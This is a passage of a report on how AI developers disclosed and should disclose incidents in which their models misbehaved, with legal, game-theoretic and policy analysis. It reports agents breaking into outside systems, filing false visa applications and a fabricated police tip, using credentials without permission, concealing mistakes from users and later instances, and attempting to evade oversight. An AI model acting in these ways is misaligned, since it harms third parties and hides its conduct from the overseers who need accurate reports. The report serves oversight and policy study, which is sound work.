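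Data-breach laws come closer to what an affected party needs. All 50 states require companies to notify people, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The requirements vary by state, and no general federal law requires such notice. Most of the rogue attacks reported in 2026 did not expose personal data, according to Fischer and Presta, so these laws would seldom have applied. For example, an agent can read a company's source code and passwords without exposing any customer's details.

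The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can also act against companies that mislead people about safety, which could include concealing a known security weakness, according to CNA. This power gives developers a reason to be careful about what they say in public, but it sets no deadline for disclosure. CNA concludes that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour in a test if the behaviour has caused no data breach, investor loss or consumer harm and triggers no industry-specific rule.

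### Twenty visa applications

On 4 October 2026, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the administration's AI policy. He gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it.

Its first test came four days later, on 8 October, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through the department's public website. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the model sent one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not compromised the department's systems.

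PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August applications to 2025, which would mean they went unnoticed for more than a year. MeriTalk (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that all 20 were filed between May and August 2026. The 2026 date seems more likely because UA.News gives the months without a year, as news reports usually do for the current year.

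Anthropic had found the incidents in late September, according to an Axios report relayed by the Polish broadcaster TVN24 in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. The State Department therefore learned of them at least eight days after Anthropic did. The delay probably did little harm in this case because the department had no break-in to contain, though it could have used the time to remove the applications and check for others.

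The Force responded on Friday 9 October with a statement telling the whole industry that companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately, repair the harm and prevent a repetition. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", it said. According to TVN24, the Force called this a critical national security obligation and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. It also demanded that Anthropic be fully and immediately open with the affected organisations and the public.

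### Does the demand have legal force?

The Force's statement probably doesn't create a duty to report by itself. In American law, such a duty normally comes from a statute or from a rule that an agency makes under one, and press accounts of the statement mention neither. They also report that the Force named no penalty or means of enforcement. Eight days later, Clayton still treated the matter as unsettled, citing the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. The Force wouldn't need to consider this if its statement had already created the duty.

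A company might still obey. In the registration statement for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that government bodies could single it out for investigations, enforcement actions or licensing restrictions because of its public positions on AI. The government had already designated it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. A company in that position has good reason to answer the White House promptly, whatever the law requires.

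Informal pressure is a bad substitute for a rule. The Force's reported demand doesn't specify whether "immediately" runs from the event, from its detection or from the moment a company confirms that its own model was responsible. Anthropic could have disclosed too late if the clock started at the event, but on time if it started at confirmation. Immediate disclosure and full disclosure also conflict, because no developer has the full facts on the first day. A developer that must tell the public as soon as it tells the affected party may reveal a weakness before anyone has had time to fix it. Voluntary guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a control incident a week later, but it didn't make the Force's demand law.

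Clayton also wants companies to accept liability. He said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." That view is defensible, but a company's lawyers will consider it alongside the demand for immediate disclosure. Under the European NIS2 directive, notification doesn't itself increase liability. The accounts of the Force's demand mention no such protection.

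### What the federal government may do next

On 17 October, Clayton described a reporting process, which was still being designed, as one of the Force's central priorities. He wanted it to be timely and comprehensive so that companies and federal agencies could identify harm and coordinate their response. Six weeks later, Fischer and Presta said companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

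The Force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, gave some idea of them in a television interview on 12 October, MeriTalk reported. He said developers must test products before release and notify the government when problems arise. He said independent auditors might report to company boards, while officials kept the power to check compliance and take enforcement action. Officials would not simply take companies' word that they had complied, he added.

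An auditor with access to internal messages could check the discovery dates that companies report, such as the 28 September date Anthropic gave for the Philadelphia tip. But Kupor also pointed to existing product-liability law, so the Force may recommend less new regulation than Clayton's language suggests.

The state laws could make a voluntary federal guideline binding on developers that choose to follow it. Each law lets the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document in place of the state's reporting rules. If it then fails to follow that document, it breaks state law.

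Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits. New York would still require a copy of every report, sent at the same time as the federal one. A vague federal demand for immediate disclosure would be unlikely to qualify in any of the three states.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law takes precedence. If Congress passed a weaker reporting law and barred the states from going further, California's 15-day deadline could cease to apply.

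By mid-September, Congress was considering a bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. As of 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no clear federal reporting requirement. Senators were also considering another proposal that would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies were taking precautions against harm.

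The reporting bill defines incidents by a model's behaviour instead of by injury, which would avoid much of the problem with the state definition. An engineer can often recognise an attempt to evade oversight in a transcript without deciding how close it came to causing a catastrophe. But models often make such attempts in some tests, so the bill would need a threshold or a way to report minor cases in batches.

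### Australia

Australia's government was considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents when OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Both companies said they would welcome a reporting requirement, according to Information Age. Such a law is unlikely to apply to anyone before 2027. The government was also reviewing the Medicare breach and the security of its own computer systems, and considering whether the agent's actions had broken existing law. Separately, it was developing national AI standards that it expected to apply to AI companies and data-centre operators.

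The companies gave their support before anyone had settled the difficult terms. OpenAI could welcome a law with a 30-day deadline, which it would have met in the Medicare case with a day to spare. A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August, when its security team had documented the breach, would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did.

The law would also have to put the duty on the developer. Many cybersecurity rules require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it, but Services Australia didn't know it had anything to report. The developer in that case was American, so Australia would need a law that applies to foreign companies whose agents enter Australian systems.

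A law confined to cybersecurity would cover the Medicare portal but might miss incidents like Anthropic's. The invented police tip and the false visa application were both submitted through forms that anyone could use, and neither compromised a computer system. The government could include such cases by defining an incident as an unauthorised action by an AI agent, even if it didn't breach security.

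Australia could also name a single recipient for AI incident reports. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal took nine days to get from a public inbox to the national cyber authorities, and a shorter deadline for OpenAI would not have reduced that delay. A single reporting point with staff on duty could have passed the warning to Services Australia and the cyber agencies the same day, while OpenAI was still working out what its agent had read.

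## How does competition between developers affect disclosure?

The law left most of the 2026 disclosures to the judgement of developers, who compete for customers, investors and staff. A company that announces an incident may lose business to a rival that had a similar incident and kept quiet. The rival can also use the announcement to repair its own systems without giving anything in return.

### Two developers with the same weakness

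Suppose that two developers have each had an incident, and each has to decide whether to disclose it. The values are invented:

- Disclosing costs a developer 4 in lost sales, legal fees and staff time.
- It gives the rival 6, because the rival can prevent a similar incident.
- Concealing costs 10 if somebody exposes the incident, which happens with probability p.

If p is 0.2, concealing costs 2 on average. One developer's results are then:

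| | Rival discloses | Rival conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer discloses** | −4 + 6 = +2 | −4 |
| **Developer conceals** | −2 + 6 = +4 | −2 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is better off by 2 if it conceals, whatever its rival does, so both conceal and get −2 each. If both disclosed, each would get +2.

Each developer compares the 4 it would lose by disclosing with the 10 × p it would lose on average by concealing, so disclosing is the better choice once p exceeds 0.4. The benefit of 6 doesn't affect either decision, because each developer's share of it depends on what the other one does.

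The example leaves out affected parties. If a concealed incident also cost a hospital 50, the developers would still choose silence unless the hospital could make them pay for the loss.

Real developers face each other repeatedly, so one could punish a rival that conceals an incident by withholding its own next warning. Suppose each has one incident per round, and a single discovered concealment ends their cooperation for good. If every concealment came to light, both would keep disclosing as long as they valued the next round at least a third as much as the current one. If only one in five came to light, they would have to value it at least 71 per cent as much, because most concealment would go unpunished.

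### Four ways to change the numbers

| Change | Cost of disclosing | Average cost of concealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.2) | 4 | 2 | Conceal |
| Reporting duty with a fine of 12 | 4 | 4.4 | Disclose |
| Protection from penalties | 1.5 | 2 | Disclose |
| Confidential sharing | 1.8 | 2 | Disclose |
| Better outside detection (p = 0.5) | 4 | 5 | Disclose |

**A reporting duty** adds a fine to the cost of exposure, but a developer pays the fine only if somebody finds out. To change the decision, the fine has to exceed 10 at p = 0.2 and 70 at p = 0.05. Existing fines look small by this measure. If the 4 stood for $40 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would lower the threshold for p from 40 to 39.6 per cent. A duty can still work better than this suggests, because many companies obey the law even when they could get away with breaking it.

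Protection from penalties reduces a company's loss from disclosing an incident, here from 4 to 1.5. The protection has to exclude companies that stay silent. If it also reduced the loss from exposure in the same proportion, from 10 to 3.75, the threshold would remain at 0.4. American pilots have penalties waived only if they report within ten days, which gives them a reason to report.

With **confidential sharing**, the developer loses 1 in the table. If the incident later becomes public, it loses a further 4 instead of 10, because it can show that it warned the companies at risk. Its average loss is 1.8. But if the public treated the private warning as part of a cover-up, the developer would lose the full 10 on exposure. Its average loss would then be 3, and it would do better to tell nobody. Private warnings to rivals also don't help affected parties unless somebody tells those parties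 too.

**Outside detection** works without any new law. It includes the volunteers who found the messages on the German wiki, and it would include evaluators working inside the companies. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to let such evaluators in to report incidents. He said Anthropic would do so on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. In the example, a developer that raised only its own p above 0.4 would disclose and get −4, while its silent rival got +4. If both developers raised p above 0.4, each would get +2, so Anthropic would be much better off if OpenAI kept Altman's promise.

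### When silence looks like bad news

In the example, outsiders learn nothing from silence, but in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that they sometimes can learn from it. Suppose that every developer has had an incident with a severity from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and that customers know this but can't see the scores. If no one discloses, customers will expect a developer's score to be 3, the average. Developers with a 1 or a 2 will then disclose to show that their incidents were less severe. The average among those still silent rises to 4, so developers with a 3 disclose, and then those with a 4. Only developers with a 5 stay silent, so customers can infer their score.

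Economists call this process unravelling. It requires disclosures that outsiders can verify. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two further assumptions, that disclosure costs nothing and that outsiders know the company always has the information, but neither holds for AI developers.

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption in 1983. If disclosure costs 1.2 points in the same example, the developers with a 1 and a 2 still disclose. The one with a 3 would end up with 4.2 if it disclosed, but customers assume a 4 if it doesn't, so it stays silent and the process stops. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises the general result that a company needs better news before it will disclose when the fixed cost is higher. Verrecchia later found that companies disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it hurts them more. The findings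 of an unfinished investigation are imprecise, which gives a company another reason to hold them back.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold news whose disclosure would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any news. Because silence might mean there is none, they mark the company down only a little, and the manager of a company in real trouble will gladly accept that.

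In equilibrium, the company discloses losses up to t = P × L and hides larger ones. P is the probability, given its silence, that it is hiding an incident, and L is the average loss it would be hiding. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60 per cent chance that an incident has happened, and that the loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The company then discloses losses up to 33. If it is silent, there is a 50 per cent chance that it is hiding an incident, and the average hidden loss is 67, so P × L is 33.

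| Chance that an incident has happened, as outsiders see it | Largest loss the company discloses |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10 |
| 60% | 33 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

When outsiders are certain, the company discloses everything, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. When they have little suspicion, it admits only to minor incidents.

An unfinished investigation creates the doubt in Dye's model. When a developer says it is still establishing the facts, outsiders can't tell whether that is true or whether it already knows the answer and dislikes it. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered questions about Hugging Face by saying that the company was still investigating. Nobody at the event could have checked this, though the month of work that followed suggests he was right.

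Outsiders have less doubt about what a company's silence means if they can find out that it has news, even without learning what the news is. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studied investors who sometimes discover whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to discover this, the worse the news the company is willing to disclose. If a developer said only that it had detected an incident, the effect would be similar, because its customers would know it had something to explain.

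### What share prices reveal

Cyberattacks offer a partial test of this theory, because some companies announce them and others try to keep them quiet. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared the two groups in a study of 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarised the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

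Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them, or at the same time. They had known about another 47 for at least two days but did not disclose them until an outsider found out. The researchers classified the remaining 86 as immaterial, mostly because the companies had described them that way.

| | Company disclosed | Company withheld, outsiders discovered |
|---|---|---|
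| Share price in the days around the news | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Share price in the following month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity on a 10-point index | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's own damage estimate, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 cases) | 1.81% (13 cases) |
| Average number of financial analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

Amir, Levi and Livne interpret the gap of 2.84 percentage points after a month mainly as a sign that companies hide their worst attacks, as Dye's model predicts. Some of the fall could still be investors punishing companies for their silence, though the researchers report that their result holds after they adjust for this.

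The direct measures of harm support them less firmly than the blog post implies. If the two groups were alike, gaps as large as those in the severity index and the damage estimates would turn up by chance about one time in ten. These measures also can't include attacks that nobody discovered, which may have been milder, since a large theft of customer data tends to surface when criminals use it.

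The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose. They assumed that the losses from disclosed attacks spread evenly between zero and the worst attack that a company would admit to. The worst loss is then twice the average, or 1.44 per cent. By Dye's formula it also equals P times the average withheld loss, so P is 1.44 ÷ 3.56, or about 40 per cent. On this estimate, managers disclose when investors already think there is a 40 per cent chance that an attack has happened. The threshold in the two-developer example matches this only by coincidence, because it came from invented payoffs and refers to the chance of exposure.

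Companies that analysts watched more closely disclosed more, which also fits the theory. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that companies at higher risk of lawsuits were also more likely to disclose. Lawyers often advise the opposite, but the measure of risk was crude, based only on whether a company was in the high-technology industry.

Managers who can decide when to announce bad news can also sell their shares first. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before the discovery of cyberattacks that companies had withheld. Managers traded less on this news when state law clearly required them to report an attack than when reporting depended on their own judgement. This is an argument for reporting rules with easily recognised triggers.

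None of this measures what AI developers lose by staying silent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the summer's incidents became public, and the effect of a few break-ins by a test model would be hard to detect in the share price of Google's parent company. An AI incident may also worry customers for a different reason than a hack does, because the company's own product did the damage.

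### Did the 2026 disclosures come in clusters?

In the two-developer example, p stays the same whatever the rival does. In 2026, though, one disclosure probably made others more likely, because journalists knew what to ask about and four developers had used the same supplier. If a rival's disclosure raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, each developer does best by making the same choice as the other. General silence and general openness are then both stable, and one announcement can move an industry from silence to openness.

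Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, reach a similar prediction through different reasoning. In their model, investors don't know whether a company has news, and public news about the whole industry is coming. A company can't take back a disclosure, so it has a reason to wait and see whether the public news lifts its share price further than its own announcement would. The result can be an "information blackout" before the public news, when companies volunteer nothing. If the public news is bad enough, companies release their own news immediately. Good public news slows them down, so only bad announcements cluster.

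Ten of the better-documented announcements are enough for a rough comparison with the theory.

| Case | Who told the public first | Developer's own statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | Anthropic | 30 July |
| OpenAI: tests run by Irregular | OpenAI | 4 August |
| Meta: test run by Irregular | The press | 5 August |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | By 7 September |
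| OpenAI: RubyGems, a library of software packages | Third parties | By 16 September |
| OpenAI: six reports of misaligned behaviour | OpenAI | 16 September |
| Google: three break-ins | The press | 18 September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 28 September |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police tip | The police, 9 October | 9 October |

Three developers made the first four statements within 16 days. The next case in the table came a month later, and at least four followed between 4 and 28 September. Some of this apparent clustering would occur by chance with ten announcements in less than twelve weeks, and the ten are not a random sample of the roughly 30 cases that developers disclosed.

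In seven of the ten cases, outsiders spoke publicly before the developer did. In two of those, the Medicare portal and the police tip, they knew only because the developer had told them. In the other five, the developer made its statement after someone else had exposed the incident. The Standard (2026), carrying a Reuters story, similarly reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including the RubyGems intrusion, only after third parties had made them public.

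OpenAI's batch of six reports best matches the theory of Acharya and colleagues. The earliest case dated from October 2025, and OpenAI published it about eleven months later, after two months of bad news about AI agents. The timing is consistent with a company releasing old bad news when everybody expects some, but also with OpenAI's explanation that it had only just written a framework for such reports.

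Anthropic's July disclosure fits less well. The company says it found its three cases by looking for them after OpenAI's announcement. It made the disclosure because it had learned from a competitor's news where to look, which happens in neither model. Google is a counterexample. It learned of its break-ins in late July, when there was plenty of bad news about rivals and a fairly mild case would have attracted little attention, but it said nothing for seven weeks.

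### Stated and suspected motives

OpenAI and Google have publicly given reasons for several of these decisions, including wanting to help defenders and the absence of damage. Neither company mentioned competitors in these statements, though they may have had reasons they chose not to make public.

A company about to sell shares to the public might want to hide an incident that would lower the price. However, American law makes the company liable for important omissions from the statement it files before the sale, which is a reason to publish everything beforehand. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in October, and Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI's listing would wait until 2027, a delay he attributed to safety concerns. Nothing on the public record links either company's listing to the date of a disclosure.

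The demands from rivals are better documented. Three days after OpenAI's first account, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected several of them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at its competitor Thinking Machines, wanted a detailed transcript. He asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking and how it had justified its behaviour. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said the whole industry needed to prepare for more such events.

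People outside the industry wanted much the same. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, called for far more detail and more visibility into how AI companies use their models internally. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded.

On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI's executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences. Hugging Face was an affected party, so it had a claim to information and help that a competitor didn't have.

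These demands had no visible effect on OpenAI's timetable. On 21 July, before any of them were made, the company promised a technical report but gave no date. It repeated the promise on 24 July, again without a date, and said it had to finish its review first. The report came out on 26 August. The demands may have affected how much the report contained, and OpenAI let Greenblatt take part in the outside investigation, but the company has not said that it added anything because of the demands.

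Schulman's request also illustrates the imbalance in the two-developer example. Thinking Machines would have benefited from a full transcript, while OpenAI would have borne any harm from releasing it. His questions were still reasonable, and other operators needed the answers. But a developer's call for a rival to be open is weak evidence of how open that developer would be about its own incidents.

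### Do candid companies attract more scrutiny?

Arnold and Llerena argue that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In the two-developer example, this scrutiny is part of the cost of 4. That cost falls if every developer has to report, because a report then no longer singles out the company that files it.

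The 2026 cases give the argument some support. WYSO reports that by 12 September more than 15 American states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Senator Josh Hawley had announced his own. A member of Congress wrote to Anthropic to criticize how long it had taken to notice its three break-ins, which it had disclosed before anyone else exposed them. In October the European Commission sent requests about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Press reports of those requests don't mention Google or Meta, although models from all four companies had broken out of Irregular's tests.

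But OpenAI's case is weak evidence that companies are punished for candour. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was close to identifying its source, so OpenAI would have been investigated even if it hadn't come forward, probably by angrier investigators. The attack was also the most serious of the known cases. Some of the later criticism was about silence, especially over the wiki.

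Anthropic and Google are a fairer comparison because each had three break-ins through the same supplier. Anthropic published within a week of finding its cases and spent August and September answering questions about them. Google said nothing until September, which spared it seven weeks of questions, but it then faced headlines about a cover-up. A cautious lawyer at another company might well conclude that Google fared better. However, this is only one pair of companies, and other incidents also drew attention to Anthropic.

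Asking every developer the same questions would remove some of this disadvantage. Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a company that studies the safety of advanced AI systems, listed a few that apply to any developer, such as whether its agents had ever illicitly accessed an outside service. If an authority asked every developer these questions on the same day, a company would no longer stand out for answering honestly, and outsiders could learn something from a refusal. Meinke said that the public currently relies on developers to assess such incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that recent cases show them doing neither.

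### Sharing between rivals, and antitrust law

Economists are more hopeful about private sharing than the two-developer example suggests. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two companies that sell competing products. Each company first chooses how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, then sets its price. Sharing lowers the other company's security costs and can raise sales of both products by increasing customers' confidence in them. It also brings "leakage costs" if the information escapes.

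In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, one company's sharing encourages the other to share more, unlike in the two-developer example, where a rival's candour doesn't affect a developer's choice. This is partly because a company's leakage costs are lower when its rival has also revealed problems, since neither stands out. Sharing is also more valuable when the products are close substitutes, and the benefit grows with the size of the company. Both conditions describe the leading AI developers fairly well. Even so, companies in the model share less than would be best for society, and a government would have to add incentives to close the gap.

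The model leaves out doubts about the shared information and the choice of when to share it, the two things that matter most for an unfinished investigation. Its central assumption also may not hold for AI. A bank might trust two security vendors more if it heard that they were exchanging warnings, but it might avoid buying from two AI developers if it heard that they were exchanging reports of agents breaking into companies.

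Another practical worry is that shared information will leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company that broke off relations with the CERT Coordination Center in January 2003 after accusing it of passing details of flaws to potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted a flaw in Sun Microsystems software on a public mailing list. An AI developer that sends an early warning through a shared channel has to trust everyone else on it.

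Antitrust law also limits what competing developers can share with each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and European competition law has a similar ban. Rivals can break these laws by exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as future prices or release dates. Gal-Or and Ghose's model gives some reason for concern, because sharing security information in the model also softens price competition. They describe the result as tacit collusion when one company commits to sharing before the other.

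In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted certain exchanges of threat information from antitrust law, though not price-fixing or dividing up a market. The act was set to expire in September 2025, so companies can rely on the exemption only while Congress extends it. The act also fits software flaws and attacks better than bad behaviour by an agent. A warning about an open connection on a test machine might qualify, but a report that an agent invented a police tip probably would not.

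The antitrust risk depends on what developers agree to do. If Anthropic tells its rivals that a supplier's machines are online, it helps them avoid harming third parties, and each can decide independently how to respond. An agreement among rivals to keep an incident from customers until every developer was ready would be much harder to defend. The deadlines in coordinated vulnerability disclosure have a better justification, because they give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw and then expire. Developers can lower the risk by sending warnings through an intermediary that removes anything about prices, product plans or unreleased models.

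OpenAI and Google have publicly explained several of their delays without citing antitrust law, so it may have played no part in them. Either way, lawyers would have less reason to object to an early warning than to a late one. A note that a certain kind of test can reach the internet has almost no commercial value, but a full account of the causes may describe how a developer trains its next model.

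## Which reporting rules have been proposed, and would they have worked?

OpenAI, three federal agencies and several researchers have proposed rules for the incidents that existing law leaves to developers' judgement. Most of these proposals allow a first report before the cause is known. They differ on who should receive it, and few set a deadline in days.

### OpenAI's three tracks

OpenAI promised disclosure rules on 5 September, the day after outsiders exposed its agents' use of the German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a framework would follow in the coming weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define such standards.

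OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September with the first six case reports. The framework defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The definition doesn't require harm, and the reports describe individual instances, so staff don't have to wait for a pattern before reporting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately covers "critical safety incidents", the category the state laws use.

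Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish. They put each case on one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** it aims to publish within 12 business days.
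- **Larger investigation**, or "slow track": no fixed timetable. This track is for complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third party.

According to The Standard, OpenAI told Reuters that the process should speed up reporting even when nobody has fully explained the behaviour. It also said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The process therefore sets a publication target for incidents in which a model hides a mistake from its user, but not for those in which a model breaks into another company.

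The first six cases roughly show what the targets could change. OpenAI discovered at least three of them on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It published them all on 16 September, 38 to 114 days later. With a 12-day target, the reports would have come out by 10 June, 27 July and 25 August. In one of the May cases, a model had used an exposed API key, a kind of password for software, without permission. With a report by 10 June, outsiders would have known a month before the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's models sometimes used credentials they came across.

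The longer wait probably had some benefit. One report described models leaving instructions for their later selves to conceal mistakes. OpenAI found this in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 0.27 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. A report written within six days might not have included that comparison, though OpenAI could have added it later.

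*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a process for reporting safety issues internally. That emphasis is right, because OpenAI's own senior staff decide what the company reports externally. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. It is also working on a way to report incidents to the US government.

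### The federal practices

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is much more detailed about the investigation. It sets out ten voluntary practices, summarised by National Law Review, for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. After an incident, the developer should preserve the model's weights, saved versions from training, the test environment and tamper-resistant logs. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them. These checks are sensible because the AI agents that helped METR's investigators read transcripts often made errors.

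Before restarting, the developer should rebuild from clean copies, confirm that its monitors and shut-off work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should also prepare an after-action report, and senior leaders should allow a restart only if they consider the risk acceptable. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after discovering that agents had compromised a shared service, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Such a check before the restart might have helped more than any reporting deadline.

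Under the guidance, developers should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. Once they have met their legal duties, developers can voluntarily report incidents and near misses to NIST's AI centre and the NSA's AI security centre. The public should hear "as early as feasible", where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance doesn't set a deadline in days for any of these steps.

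The agencies want voluntary reports to focus on an agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them. A cautious developer could conclude that it should wait until it has an explanation before reporting. The agencies could avoid this by accepting "cause unknown" in a first report.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, proposes a simpler form for reporting near misses, so that organisations in different countries could compare their reports. The form would record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how the operator contained it, and the effects. An engineer could fill it in without knowing why the agent crossed the boundary. The British AI Security Institute's July test, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, would fit this form.

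The TechRadar article objects that the federal guidance is written for laboratories, although none of the outside organisations the article lists was training or testing an agent. The guidance does tell laboratories to contact those organisations, but it gives the organisations no way to require this. A firmer rule may follow. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to the government.

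### Proposals from researchers

Arnold and Llerena would replace the narrow state definitions with a broader test based on which information is most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. They suggest reporting unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would be enough, even if nobody was harmed.

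Arnold and Llerena justify such a broad trigger by arguing that the first report can be short. They would keep narrower triggers for disclosures that take more work. During an emergency they would accept a simple notice, followed by a fuller report once the event was over or officials asked for it. Regulators could adjust the rules and investigate for themselves, and outside auditors could gather the facts. Arnold and Llerena don't set a number of days for the notice.

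According to Hoefer, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting systems cover near misses and encourage candid, early reports. The two aims support each other because a company that reports a near miss has usually not harmed outsiders, so it has less to fear from being candid.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes systems that take reports from developers, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. Its definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but didn't.

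*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power and aviation, and argues for compulsory reporting of incidents that occur after a system is deployed. Read strictly, that rule would exclude most of the 2026 cases, which happened in training or testing.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, which could change who knows about an incident and who decides whether to report it, but the pledge sets no reporting deadline. According to The Standard, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported Dario Amodei's wider plan for slowing AI development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for continued rapid development. Musk's general support for the plan is a weaker commitment than agreeing to admit evaluators.

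| Proposal | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | First notice | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | An employee flags misaligned behaviour | 6 or 12 business days, none for complex cases | The public | What happened and what remains unknown | OpenAI's safety and alignment staff |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | A control incident or near miss | None in days | Affected parties, federal agencies, the public | Unsanctioned actions and their explanation, with timelines and transcripts for affected parties | The developer, preferably with an independent auditor |
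| Arnold and Llerena | Information that changes the understanding of risk | None in days | Government, which may pass it on | A simple notice that an incident has happened | The developer, authorities and outside auditors |
| Outside evaluators | Evaluators learn of an incident | Depends on their agreement with the developer | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | The evaluators, alongside the developer |

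### Three cases under the proposed rules

None of these rules applied when the three cases happened, so the dates below are hypothetical. OpenAI's targets run from the day the developer knew of the incident, excluding weekends and American public holidays. The table uses New York's 72-hour deadline for Arnold and Llerena's simple notice.

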